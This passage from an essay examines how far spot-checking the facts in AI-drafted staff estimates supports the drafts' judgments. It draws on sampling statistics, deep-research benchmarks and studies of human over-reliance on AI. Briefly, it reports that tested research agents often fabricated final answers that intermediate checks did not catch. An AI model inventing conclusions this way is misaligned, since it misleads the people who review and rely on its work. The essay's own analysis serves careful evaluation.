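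People who test software and AI models have the same problem. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful output from a model. If they find none, they can put an upper limit on the harm rate for prompts like the ones they used. They can't do the same for ordinary use without a further assumption that links the two, because the harmful cases may be concentrated where the tests rarely reach. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) similarly warns that software may pass every test because all the inputs were "easy" for it, and that an assessor needs additional evidence to rule this out.

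Sampling a draft's claims also can't reveal what the draft omits. The PCAOB gives the example of a company that leaves some of its debts off its books. An auditor who samples the recorded debts will never find the others, and has to start from a different source, such as payments the company made later. Similarly, if the estimate never mentions an enemy bridging unit, a reviewer could check all forty claims without learning about it. She would have to start from the intelligence reports and see which ones the draft used.

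### When errors come in clusters

The 14 per cent limit on the model's error rate is based on the assumption that errors are independent. In a staff estimate, errors may share a cause, such as a misread order. If they do, the same number of checks provides less evidence about the error rate.

Suppose the thirty easy claims come in six paragraphs of five, and the reviewer checks four whole paragraphs because that is quicker than jumping around. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models (2026)* traces it to the survey statistician Leslie Kish's work of 1965 and defines it as the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have had under simple random sampling. For clusters of equal size it is approximately

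1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of checks in each cluster and ρ is the intra-cluster correlation, the share of all the variation that lies between clusters. If ρ is 0, two claims in the same paragraph are no more alike than two claims in different paragraphs. If it is 1, the claims in a paragraph are all right or all wrong together, and after checking one of them the reviewer gains nothing from the other four.

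With five checks per paragraph and an assumed ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. Her twenty checks are therefore equivalent to 20 / 3 = 6.7, or about seven, independent ones. Using 6.7 instead of 20 in the simple formula raises the limit on the error rate from 14 per cent to 36 per cent.

The 36 per cent is rough. Kaur cautions that the design effect corrects a variance, and that putting the reduced sample size into a formula for independent trials is only a heuristic. She recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the error rate vary between clusters. For four paragraphs of five claims with the same ρ, it gives a limit of about 29 per cent. Both limits are at least double the original 14 per cent.

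Nobody has measured ρ for AI-drafted staff estimates, and 0.5 may be too high or too low. But clustering can be substantial in other tests of language models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako, 2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can lead to seriously misplaced confidence.

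The reviewer's other limit, the one on this document, depends on how she draws the sample. If she draws claims one at a time at random from the whole list, the limit of two errors in thirty holds however the errors cluster, because it depends only on the randomness of her draw. It doesn't hold if she draws whole paragraphs. Suppose two of the six paragraphs are wrong from beginning to end. Four paragraphs drawn at random have a 1 in 15 chance of missing both, or 6.7 per cent, which is above the 5 per cent cut-off. So after twenty clean checks, she could not rule out that all ten remaining easy claims are wrong.

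### How easy claims could support the hard ones

The same model wrote both the easy and the hard claims, so the results of checking the easy ones could be some evidence about the hard ones. The sampling limits don't account for this. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using such background knowledge when no errors have appeared, on the ground that it is "better to be candid than conservative".

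The following example is favourable to that inference. Suppose the model is either sound or unsound on this subject, and the reviewer considers the two equally likely before checking anything. If it is sound, 99 per cent of its easy claims and 80 per cent of its hard ones are right. If it is unsound, the figures are 90 and 50 per cent. These odds and percentages are assumptions, chosen so that accuracy on easy claims is clearly connected to accuracy on hard ones. Before any checks, her confidence in a hard claim is halfway between 80 and 50 per cent, or 65 per cent.

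Then she makes her twenty checks and finds no error. A sound model would pass all twenty with probability 0.99^20, or 82 per cent, and an unsound one with probability 0.90^20, or 12 per cent. Since she started from even odds, the probability that the model is sound is now 82 ÷ (82 + 12), or 87 per cent. Her confidence in a hard claim becomes 0.87 × 80 + 0.13 × 50, or 76 per cent.

On these assumptions, the easy checks are relevant to the judgments and raise her confidence by 11 points. But she should still expect two or three of the ten hard claims to be wrong, down from three or four. More passes can't raise her confidence above 80 per cent, because even a sound model gets a fifth of its judgments wrong. The calculation also assumes that the twenty passes are independent, given whether the model is sound. If clustering means they provide only as much evidence as seven independent passes,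 her confidence rises to about 70 per cent instead of 76.

A single failure changes her confidence in a hard claim much more than a single pass does. An error on her first check lowers it from 65 per cent to 53, while a pass raises it only to 65.7. Sound and unsound models both pass most easy checks, so a pass is only 1.1 times as likely from a sound model, while an error is ten times as likely from an unsound one. It takes about 24 passes to cancel out one failure.

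The comparison is different for a whole batch of checks. If nineteen of the twenty claims pass and one fails, her confidence in a hard claim falls four points to 61 per cent. The clean batch raised it by 11 points, so it was the stronger evidence. If she checks all thirty easy claims and finds one error, her confidence rises to 68 per cent, because an unsound model would have made three errors on average. She would still have to correct the error, which could be serious in itself.

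Kaur found the same reversal in safety tests. In her example, evaluators use 520 prompts to decide whether a model's harm rate is at a given level or half that level. When the higher level is 1 per cent, a run with no harmful output is 1.4 times as informative as a run with exactly one. When it is 0.1 per cent, the run with one harmful output is 1.7 times as informative as the clean run. If harm is rare, evaluators expect a clean run at either rate, so they learn little from getting one.

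The inference depends on how much sound and unsound models differ in accuracy on the easy claims. The next table changes only the unsound model's accuracy on those claims.

| Easy claims that an unsound model gets right | Confidence in a hard claim after 20 passes | Confidence after a single check that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 51% |
| 90% | 76% | 53% |
| 95% | 71% | 55% |
| 98% | 67% | 60% |
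| 99% | 65% | 65% |

In the last row, easy accuracy is 99 per cent whether or not the model is sound, as one would expect of a model that looks up its facts, for example by copying the M1's fuel consumption from the Army's table. Twenty passes then leave the reviewer's confidence at 65 per cent, where it started, and a failure does the same. Kaur makes the same point about safety tests that safe and unsafe models pass equally often.

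When developers give a model better access to reference documents, its easy claims become more reliable but less useful as evidence about its judgments. Older systems got facts wrong when they didn't understand a subject, so a reviewer who remembers them may still treat correct facts as a sign of understanding when they no longer are.

Twenty clean checks on the easy claims should raise the reviewer's confidence in the hard ones only if a model that is reliable on the facts also makes better judgments. If 65 per cent of the model's judgments are right whether or not it is reliable on the facts, twenty passes may convince her that it is, but her confidence in its judgments stays at 65 per cent.

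A single check can be more informative than twenty easy ones if sound and unsound models perform very differently on it. Kaur illustrates this with an invented test that detects 90 per cent of problems and gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of cases without one. Suppose the reviewer had an equally accurate check for soundness, perhaps an hour with an engineer who knows the river valley and can question the draft's reasoning about rain. One pass would raise the probability that the model is sound to 90 per cent and her confidence in a hard claim to 77 per cent, slightly higher than after twenty easy checks. It is not known whether such an hour would distinguish sound models from unsound ones that well.

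### Checking the inputs to a judgment

Easy checks can also support a hard claim more directly, when that claim depends on the facts the reviewer checked. Suppose the forecast of a main attack along the northern road rests on five inputs: the positions of a tank battalion, an artillery group and a supply depot, the capacity of a bridge, and the width of the road. Assume each input has a 97 per cent chance of being right and, if all five are right, the inference from them to the forecast has a 75 per cent chance of being right.

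If the inputs are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.97^5, or 86 per cent. Multiplying by 0.75 gives 64 per cent for the forecast as a whole. If the reviewer confirms all five inputs, the first factor becomes 1, and her confidence in the forecast rises to 75 per cent.

Auditors multiply separate risks in a similar way. In an appendix, the PCAOB describes a model for planning how much to rely on a sample. In its example, a company's own controls would miss half of all material errors, and the auditor's other tests would miss 30 per cent of those. A sample with a 33 per cent risk of missing an error then keeps the combined risk at about 5 per cent (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.33 ≈ 0.05). The PCAOB presents the model as a planning aid, not as a formula that includes every factor.

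Both percentages for the forecast are also assumptions, as is the rule that it is right only if every input is right. A forecast based on a wrong position could still be right by luck. Allowing for that, her confidence before checking should have been a little above 64 per cent, and the checks raised it by less than 11 points.

Confirming inputs helps her more when a judgment has more of them. With twenty inputs at 97 per cent each, the chance that all are right is only 54 per cent, and the forecast starts with a 41 per cent chance of being right. Confirming every input still raises that to 75 per cent, but only inputs to this judgment count. The forecast doesn't depend on how much fuel the brigade's own tanks burn, so confirming that figure doesn't change the forecast's chance of being right, except through whatever it shows about the model's soundness.

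The reviewer gains less if she only confirms that the draft copied its inputs correctly from the reports. Suppose copying errors account for one of the three percentage points of doubt about each input. Checking the five copies then raises confidence in each input from 97 to 98 per cent, and in the forecast from 64 to 68 per cent, compared with 75 per cent if she had confirmed the inputs themselves.

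Once the inputs are certain, checking them further can't reduce the remaining 25 points of doubt, which all concern the inference. If an experienced analyst could raise confidence in the inference from 75 to 90 per cent, confidence in the forecast would be 77 per cent with none of the inputs checked and 90 per cent with all of them confirmed. Whether the reviewer should spend the next ten minutes on the inputs or the inference depends on how long each job takes.

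## Whether factual errors predict errors of inference in AI reports

The reviewer's twenty clean checks raised her confidence in the hard claims only because the calculation assumed that a model that gets more facts right also makes better judgments. Researchers have collected data on both factual accuracy and judgment by testing deep research systems, which search the web in many steps and then write a long report with citations. Like a staff estimate, such a report contains easy and hard claims.

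### How claim-by-claim testing works

Most tests of factual accuracy follow three steps. A language model splits the report into single claims, so a sentence with two assertions becomes two claims. A program then finds the source the report cites for each claim. Finally, a model compares each claim with its source and gives a verdict, and the program combines the verdicts into a score.

In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested 100 reports from each of four commercial systems. They scored each pairing of a claim with a source as 1 if the source fully supported the claim, 0 if it partly supported it and −1 if it did not support it. Reports from OpenAI's system had an average of 109 pairs, and the source fully supported the claim in 71 per cent of them.

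Reports don't repeat a citation in every sentence, so a program that checks only sentences with citation markers misses much of the text. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, found that 37.5 per cent of the claims a source could confirm had no marker of their own. Their program sorts every claim into one of six classes, traces unmarked claims back to the earlier sentences they depend on, and uses those sentences' citations. This raises the share of all source-confirmable claims that it can check from 62.5 to about 91 per cent.

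| Class | Type of claim | Example | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Has its own citation | Some solar cells exceed 45 per cent efficiency | Compares it with the source |
| B | Relies on a citation in the same section | The layered structure explains the gain | Compares it with the borrowed source |
| C | Relies on a citation in an earlier section | The findings confirm earlier studies | Compares it with the borrowed source |
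| D | Recaps the report | This paper reviewed recent advances | Accepts it as valid |
| E | Needs no citation | Photosynthesis converts light into chemical energy | Accepts it as valid |
| F | Needs a source but has none | These panels last 50 years | Leaves it unchecked |

The program makes mistakes. Two experts examined 100 claims and found 82 supported by their sources and 5 unsupported. The version of the checker that Han and colleagues adopted classified 77 per cent of those 87 correctly, while labelling every claim as supported would have been correct for 94 per cent. At least 15 of the checker's 20 errors must have been supported claims that it failed to confirm. It classified 88.5 per cent correctly in a second set, which included claims the researchers had deliberately falsified. A report's low score for facts may therefore be partly due to the checker's errors.

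### What the program does with a judgment

Some methods exclude judgments when they extract claims. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, describe the claims that standard methods extract as "minimal factual units that are objective and unambiguous". They wanted each claim in their own tests to describe a unique characteristic of a single entity. The judgment that a northern attack is more likely than a southern one doesn't fit that description, because it compares two possibilities. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, run a second pass over the extracted claims to make sure each is a single, verifiable statement.

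DEER's program extracts everything, including opinions. The instructions that Han and colleagues give it put subjective claims and the author's opinions in class E, which needs no citation. They also warn that a report's conclusions do not belong in class E and need evidence like any other specific claim. The forecast of a main attack along the northern road could therefore end up in several places:

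- As an opinion (class E), it counts as valid without a check.
- As a claim without a source (class F), it also goes unchecked.
- As a claim that relies on an earlier citation (class C), it inherits the intelligence report that gave the enemy's positions. The program then looks for the forecast in that report. If the report only lists positions, the forecast fails, however good the reasoning behind it. If an analyst made the same forecast in the report, it passes, although the analyst may be wrong.

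None of these outcomes depends on whether the positions make a northern attack likely. The program also chooses between them unreliably. Experts labelled all 728 claims in two reports, and the researchers compared the program's labels with the experts' using F1, a score that penalises both missed and wrong labels and reaches 100 for perfect agreement. The program scored 67.5 on the six classes and 79 on the simpler question of whether a source could confirm the claim.

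Suppose the program treats all ten hard claims in the invented estimate as opinions and finds a supporting source for all thirty easy ones. The estimate then scores 30 out of 30 for factual accuracy and 30 out of 40 for evidence coverage, the share of all claims that a source could confirm. DEER also measures the amount of information in a report by adding the supported claims to those in classes D and E, which gives 40. All three figures would be the same even if all ten hard claims were wrong.

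Han and colleagues assess the analysis separately. GPT-5.2 scores each report on 101 items, including whether its claims follow from the facts without leaps. Experts give the model guidance on what a good report on that topic has to contain. On 45 reports, five AI models' scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.73 on average with this guidance, compared with 0.64 without it. Two experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.81. But the experts gave each report only one mark for overall quality, so the comparison doesn't show how well an AI judge recognises bad reasoning in particular.

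Someone also has to know the answer before they can write the guidance. DEER's fifty tasks come from exam questions that experts had already solved. One task is to determine when a standard algorithm converges, and its guidance names the theorem that gives the answer. Nobody can write such guidance for a forecast of an enemy's next move.

### Two benchmarks that disagree

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent scores for both facts and reasoning, based on reports that nine systems wrote on the same 40 questions. Its Evidence score covers the quality of the sources and how well they support the claims. Its Reasoning score covers the depth of the analysis, its stated assumptions and the validity of its inferences. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

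| System | Evidence | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Deep Research (GPT-6) | 86.1 | 74.8 |
| LongCat-DeepResearch | 83.6 | 82.6 |
| Kimi Researcher (Kimi K3) | 76.6 | 70.2 |
| Claude Research (Claude Opus 5) | 69.6 | 52.0 |
| MiniMax Agent (MiniMax M3) | 60.9 | 47.3 |
| GPT Researcher (GPT-5.5) | 59.1 | 36.4 |
| DuMate Deep Research | 50.2 | 35.1 |
| Gemini Deep Research (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | 46.1 | 35.5 |
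| Qwen Deep Research (Qwen 3.8 Max) | 39.6 | 16.1 |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.97, where 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. On this evidence, systems that are good with sources are also good at reasoning.

The result from DEER is very different. Its corresponding measures, both on a ten-point scale, are analytical soundness and information integrity, which mostly measures how well sources support the claims. Across the eight systems in DEER that search the web, the correlation between the two scores is 0.07, which is practically zero. OpenAI's deep research system had the best integrity score (6.97) but scored only 5.33 for analysis. GPT-5.2 with ordinary web search had the best analysis score of the eight (6.05) and the second-lowest integrity score (5.57).

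Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the two teams score reports. Wu and colleagues used one model, GPT-5.5, to judge both evidence and reasoning, and the results of source checks can affect both scores. In one case, Gemini's system described a machine that removes alcohol from wine but cited a study of a different process. After the source check found the mismatch, the judge lowered the report's score on an evidence item from 4 to 3 out of 5. It also widened a rival report's lead in a comparison of how well the two explained the separation process. Both changes may be fair, but they make the evidence and reasoning scores more likely to move together. DEER instead uses GPT-5-mini to check the claims and GPT-5.2 to judge the analysis.

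The systems in CompareDR also differ more in quality. DEER's eight systems score between 4.44 and 6.05 for analysis, and a correlation is harder to see in such a narrow range. With eight or nine systems, one unusual result can change either correlation considerably. Fan and colleagues' results for four systems are inconclusive. Qwen's system came first for both average support and insight, while OpenAI's had the most fully supported claims but came third for insight.

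Wu and colleagues assess reasoning only by comparing pairs of reports, so a Reasoning score of 74.8 shows how a system does against the other eight, not that three quarters of its inferences are right. All nine could make the same mistake without losing points. When a human reviewer compared 80 pairs of reports, the automatic judge agreed with the reviewer 79 per cent of the time on reasoning and only 59 per cent on evidence. The Evidence scores may therefore be less reliable than the Reasoning scores.

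Even a true correlation of 0.97 between systems would help the reviewer little, because she already knows which model wrote her draft. She needs to know whether, among drafts by the same model, those with more accurate facts also have better judgments. Both teams scored facts and analysis in the same reports (800 for DEER and 360 for CompareDR), but neither team's main results include a correlation between the two scores among reports by the same system.

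### Changing the facts or the analysis alone

DEER allows one comparison within the same model, because Han and colleagues ran three models both with and without web search, with reasoning mode on in both cases.

| Model | Integrity without search | Integrity with search | Analysis without search | Analysis with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 1.14 | 5.10 | 5.32 | 4.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.27 | 6.92 | 5.70 | 5.14 |
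| GPT-5.2 | 2.11 | 5.57 | 6.21 | 6.05 |

Search greatly improved the support for the claims, but the analysis got slightly worse in all three models. Han and colleagues suggest that combining many outside sources can blur an argument. Without search, a model has few real sources to cite, so its low integrity score partly reflects missing citations rather than false statements. But the reviewer's easy checks also depend on sources, so a draft written with search would pass many more of them than one the same model wrote without it, even though its judgments would be no better.

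Wu and colleagues instead tried to change the quality of reports while keeping their facts. An AI system rewrote each of 40 reports three times, to make one version better, one worse and one equally good. The editing plans concentrated on analysis, qualification of claims, synthesis and presentation. Human reviewers confirmed that all 40 versions meant to be worse were worse. Someone who checked only the facts would have had little chance of telling these versions from the originals.

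The automatic judge in this experiment, a DeepSeek model, recognised 32 of the 40 improvements but only 19 of the 40 deteriorations, even after the researchers had tuned its threshold on the same reports. The changes most often targeted reasoning, though some concerned only readability. The experiment shows that a report's reasoning can get worse while its facts stay the same. Because the researchers made the changes deliberately, the experiment can't show how often this happens in ordinary drafts.

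### Where factual errors gather

When errors cluster, a reviewer learns less from each check. Errors can cluster by their position in a text. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four small models summarise documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The long summaries were up to 30 per cent of the length of the original. The researchers divided each summary into five equal parts and scored how well the document supported the claims in each part.

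On the longest Wikipedia articles, the five parts of Llama-3.1-8B's summaries scored 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61, from first to last. Its scores declined similarly on scientific papers and government reports. Mistral-7B's scores mostly did not decline. At six of the eight article lengths, the last part of its summaries scored at least as high as the average of the other four.

Yang and colleagues suspect that a model draws more and more on the text it has already written and less on the document. They measured attention, the weight a model gives to each piece of earlier text when it produces the next word. Near the end of a summary, Llama's attention shifted toward its own output, while Mistral's stayed roughly even. When Llama summarised the documents in chunks and then merged the results, the last part's score rose from 0.64 to 0.75, which fits this explanation. Scores for human-written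 summaries of news articles recovered toward the end, so the decline isn't simply a feature of summaries. All four models are old and small by current standards, and newer ones may behave differently.

A decline of this size would hardly affect the reviewer's sample. If Llama's scores were shares of correct claims, position would explain only about 1 per cent of the variation between claims. That is an intra-cluster correlation of 0.01, compared with the 0.5 assumed for the invented estimate. Her twenty checks would then be about as informative as nineteen independent ones. Other causes could produce much stronger clustering. A staff estimate ends with its recommendation, but Yang and colleagues scored only factual support, so their results don't show whether judgments also get worse toward the end.

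A second form of clustering arises when a model builds on an earlier mistake. Zhan and colleagues tested six research agents on 100 tasks they chose because such systems tend to make errors on them. They divided each run into thirds and looked for later errors that followed logically from earlier ones. In Google's and OpenAI's systems, more than 57 per cent of the errors that started such a chain came in the first third. In Salesforce's open-source system, more than 40 per cent of errors came in the last third.

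Zhan and colleagues call this a domino effect, but in the five systems whose plans they could observe, only 0.2 to 1.8 per cent of planned steps were based on an earlier false claim. Most links in the chains must therefore be between claims, and some of the linked claims may restate the same error. Restated errors still matter to a reviewer, because a draft that contains one probably contains others like it.

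Errors can also pass from one model to the next. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the question and all the previous answers. In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score, which measures unsupported and inconsistent content, fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last.

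Factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. Both could happen if later agents drop or soften doubtful statements and lose some correct detail. Jamshidi and colleagues describe a trade-off between suppressing hallucinations and preserving facts. If a staff had a second model revise the first one's draft, a reviewer might find fewer suspicious claims even though the text was slightly less accurate.

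### One bad source or one missing fact

Many claims can also be wrong together because they come from the same source. Fan and colleagues observe that deep research systems often depend too heavily on a few sources and repeat their content across sections. Han and colleagues found that the systems they tested tended to use few references.

Suppose one intelligence report puts a tank battalion ten kilometres too far north. The draft uses the report for the battalion's position, the enemy's strength on the northern road and the time the tanks need to reach the river. All three claims are wrong, but a reviewer who checks each one against the report won't find the errors, because they came from the report. The reviewer would need a second, independent report on the battalion.

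A missing fact can be even harder to notice. Zhan and colleagues sorted the passages each agent retrieved into groups with similar meanings and checked which groups it used. Among the most relevant groups, the agents ignored 84 per cent of the small ones and 74 per cent of the large ones, and all six systems showed the same pattern. A fact that appears in one passage is therefore more likely to be left out than one that many passages repeat.

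For the brigade, that fact might be the enemy bridging unit that the draft never mentions. Without it, the draft may be wrong about where the enemy will attack, when he will commit his reserve and which of the brigade's plans is least risky. These errors fall among the hard claims, so all thirty easy ones could still be correct.

### Supported claims and wrong answers

Some tests check whether the final answer is right, which is closer to testing a conclusion. Zhan and colleagues included 50 questions that call for a definite answer, but they had altered half of them so that the correct response was to say no answer exists. Each system had two attempts at each question and got credit if either was right. The table compares these results with the share of claims across all 100 tasks that had no supporting source or cited the wrong one.

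| System | Claims without proper support | Answerable questions right | Unanswerable questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 22% | 12% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 22% | 28% | 28% |
| Perplexity | 22% | 16% | 32% |
| Qwen | 23% | 0% | 72% |
| Grok | 28% | 24% | 8% |
| Salesforce | 32% | 0% | 80% |

Gemini, OpenAI and Perplexity had the same share of badly supported claims, but they got 6, 28 and 24 per cent of the 50 questions right, respectively. Salesforce's system had the worst support but the highest score, 40 per cent, because it reported no answer to most questions and half of the 50 had none. How often a system reported no answer affected its score more than the accuracy of its claims did. The questions were unusually difficult, and the comparison covers only six systems.

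The same researchers also traced individual failures back to their first serious error. In most systems, a fabricated claim in an intermediate summary often came before a wrong answer. This is some evidence that factual errors lead to wrong conclusions within a single piece of work, but it is weaker if fabricated claims also often came before right answers. That could have been the case on tasks where at least a fifth of all claims lacked proper support.

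They also found that the commercial systems often made up a final answer in runs where the checks had detected no earlier hallucination. A reviewer who had confirmed every intermediate claim in such a run would have had no warning that the conclusion was invented.

### Whether a slip reveals carelessness

An officer who gets a bridge's load limit wrong may have been tired, rushed or indifferent. Any of these could also have affected his judgment of the enemy, so the mistake gives a reviewer reason to distrust the rest of his work. A factual error in an AI draft is a reason to distrust its judgments only if something about how the model produced the draft damages both.

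Too little reasoning before a model answers could cause both kinds of error. Han and colleagues ran three models with their reasoning mode on and off, without web search. For GPT-5.2, switching it on raised the integrity score from 1.07 to 2.11 and the analysis score from 4.85 to 6.21. For Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, analysis improved by only 0.26 and 0.12 points, and integrity fell slightly. A badly supported claim in a GPT-5.2 draft might therefore be a sign that someone ran the model with too little reasoning, but it would hardly be a sign of that in a draft from the other two. The reviewer could also simply ask the staff which setting they used.

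A difficult subject could also cause errors of both fact and inference. The systems tested in DEER generally scored higher on artificial intelligence, engineering and psychology than on history and physics. Jamshidi and colleagues found more hallucination on abstract subjects than on well-documented scientific ones. If a model has poor information about river crossings, it may get both the equipment and the enemy's options wrong. A mistake about how a pontoon bridge works would then be a better reason to doubt the forecast than a misspelled unit name.

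A factual error is also weaker evidence of faulty inference when factual errors are common. If 22 per cent of a draft's claims lack proper support, as in the better systems that Zhan and colleagues tested, twenty independent checks will find at least one such claim 99 per cent of the time. Almost every draft would fail, including those with good judgments. In the earlier calculation, a single failed check cut the reviewer's confidence in a hard claim from 65 to 53 per cent, because a sound model got only 1 per cent of easy claims wrong. If sound models got 20 per cent wrong and unsound ones 25 per cent, the same failure would lower her confidence only to 63 per cent.

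She can still learn from the error itself. If the draft has the wrong distance to the river, she can trace that figure to the judgments that use it without having to decide whether the model was careless.

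## Experiments on what people check in AI answers

When reviewers find that the facts in an AI's analysis are correct, they may treat this as stronger evidence that its judgments are sound than it is. Whether they do is an empirical question, and researchers have run many experiments on how people use AI answers.

The experiments are relevant to two habits. People may check a claim less often when checking it requires more time, skill or access. They may also trust an unchecked claim more because other claims have passed. Both habits leave hard claims unchecked, so evidence of one is easily mistaken for evidence of the other. The partial-checking trap requires the second habit.

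The experiments also measure different things, which matters because a student can start more checks without catching more errors. In *Beyond checking*, a review of research on university students, Wei and Shang (2026) distinguish between starting a check, doing it well, succeeding at it, and deciding whether to rely on the answer.

### Warnings about AI errors

Researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then had them use it for related tasks under a time limit. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that students warned about the summaries were significantly more likely to verify them. The warning had no significant effect on the mathematics problems, where few students checked the answers. The article gives no rates, and finding a significant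 effect on only one task doesn't prove that the effects differed.

A mathematical answer is easy to verify for someone who can redo the calculation quickly, but checking takes much more effort for a student who would need ten minutes to solve the problem. That could explain the low rate of checking, and some students did say that the time limit had made them check less. Others said they had trusted AI's mathematical abilities from the start, which would lower the rate even if checking took no effort.

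In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned final-year high school students to a control group or to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and its proper use. The students then solved maths puzzles using ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong ones 52.1 per cent of the time, and reading the text didn't reduce this over-reliance. This figure doesn't measure how often students skipped checking, because it includes any who tried to check and missed the error.

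Warnings can also change people's opinion of AI without changing how they use a particular answer. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 participants in total, on a misleading AI-generated article. An advance warning that discredited AI as a source lowered general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on people's reasoning. A simple disclaimer, tested in one of the experiments, had no effect either.

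In a Wharton School experiment described by Scientific American, participants learned after each item whether they had been right and earned cash for correct answers. Both measures reduced deference to faulty AI, but neither eliminated it. A staff officer can get such feedback on a distance or a fuel rate, but learns whether a forecast was right only after the attack.

### Answers people can't judge for themselves

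Some AI systems show users the reasons for a prediction, in the hope that faulty reasons will help them spot wrong answers. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, tested this with 200 people, who read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options: teacher, professor, physician, surgeon and psychologist. All participants saw an AI model's prediction, and 97 also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against it. Each participant judged 14 biographies that the model had classified correctly and five that it had misclassified, and received no feedback.

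The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they classified the same biographies without AI. If *a* is the share who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty is

1 − (*a* − 0.2) / 0.8

The 0.2 is the smallest share that the most popular of five answers can have. Difficulty is therefore 0 when everyone agrees, 1 when people split evenly, and 0.5 when 60 per cent choose the same profession. The biographies that the model got wrong ranged in difficulty from 0.1 to 0.66.

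On easy biographies, highlighting the words the model picked out made people less likely to accept a wrong prediction. This benefit shrank and then disappeared as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones the highlights may have made people more likely to accept the error. Zhang and colleagues had expected no effect on the easy biographies, because people could judge those unaided. Their explanation is that people can recognise bad reasons only when they already know the answer. For example, readers who can tell that a biography describes a surgeon will notice if the model has highlighted the wrong words, but if they are unsure, they may take those words as support for the prediction.

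The model was a simple classifier, not a language model, and every biography had a correct answer, so even the difficult ones weren't hard claims in the full sense. But participants couldn't settle them from anything on the screen and were in much the same position as a reviewer reading about the northern road.

Explanations can help even when a task is difficult. Zhang and colleagues discuss an earlier maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI in the more difficult tasks when they made its answer easy to verify. A large maze is hard to solve but has one clear solution, and an explanation can make that solution easier to confirm. The effort needed to verify an answer seems to matter more than the difficulty of finding it.

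Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose participants who couldn't verify the answers they were shown. They recruited 125 high school graduates and showed each one eight answers to problems from India's engineering entrance exam, four right and four wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. They were split into five groups of 25, and each group saw different material with the answers. The table converts the published results into the share of right and wrong answers that each group accepted.

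| Material shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. The table gives stronger evidence of persuasion than of a failure to inform. A one-sided argument increased acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by five, and with about 100 wrong answers judged in each group, the five-point increase could easily be chance. The researchers measure false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This share was highest, at 47 per cent, in the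 group that saw no supporting material and lowest, at 41 per cent, in the group that saw arguments for and against. Even that last group judged only 60 per cent of the answers correctly, when guessing would have given 50.

People may also give up a correct judgment. Scientific American describes simulated drone strikes in which participants classified images as showing civilians or enemy combatants, and a robot then gave random feedback on each decision. Their first assessments were mostly accurate, but they reversed most of the ones the robot disagreed with.

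### Explanations, sources and passages

Explanations and sources have different effects when people can open the sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) gave 308 participants difficult factual questions with prepared answers attributed to a fictional model called Theta. The answers varied in whether they were right, included supporting details, and had clickable sources. Every participant saw several combinations.

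Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources also increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. A reviewer can look for contradictions in the argument for a forecast even without a source that settles whether the forecast is right.

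A source may affect people even if they don't open it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, note that participants in an earlier question-answering experiment opened at least one of the listed sources only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. They suggest that the names of credible sources may have influenced participants more than the contents did.

In one experiment, 208 participants each assessed eight claims from fact-checking sites, and for each claim they saw an AI system's verdict and its stated certainty. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the system's uncertainty. Participants could open the evidence with one click on the same screen, but they couldn't see where it came from. They had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. In every condition, participants overwhelmingly named the evidence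 as the most useful information. They used it less when they had an explanation, but turned to it when the explanation seemed inadequate. Those who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the evidence.

These results suggest that people will look at evidence if it takes little effort. But comparing them with the 22 to 28 per cent is risky, because the tasks differed and the later participants knew that their job was to assess claims.

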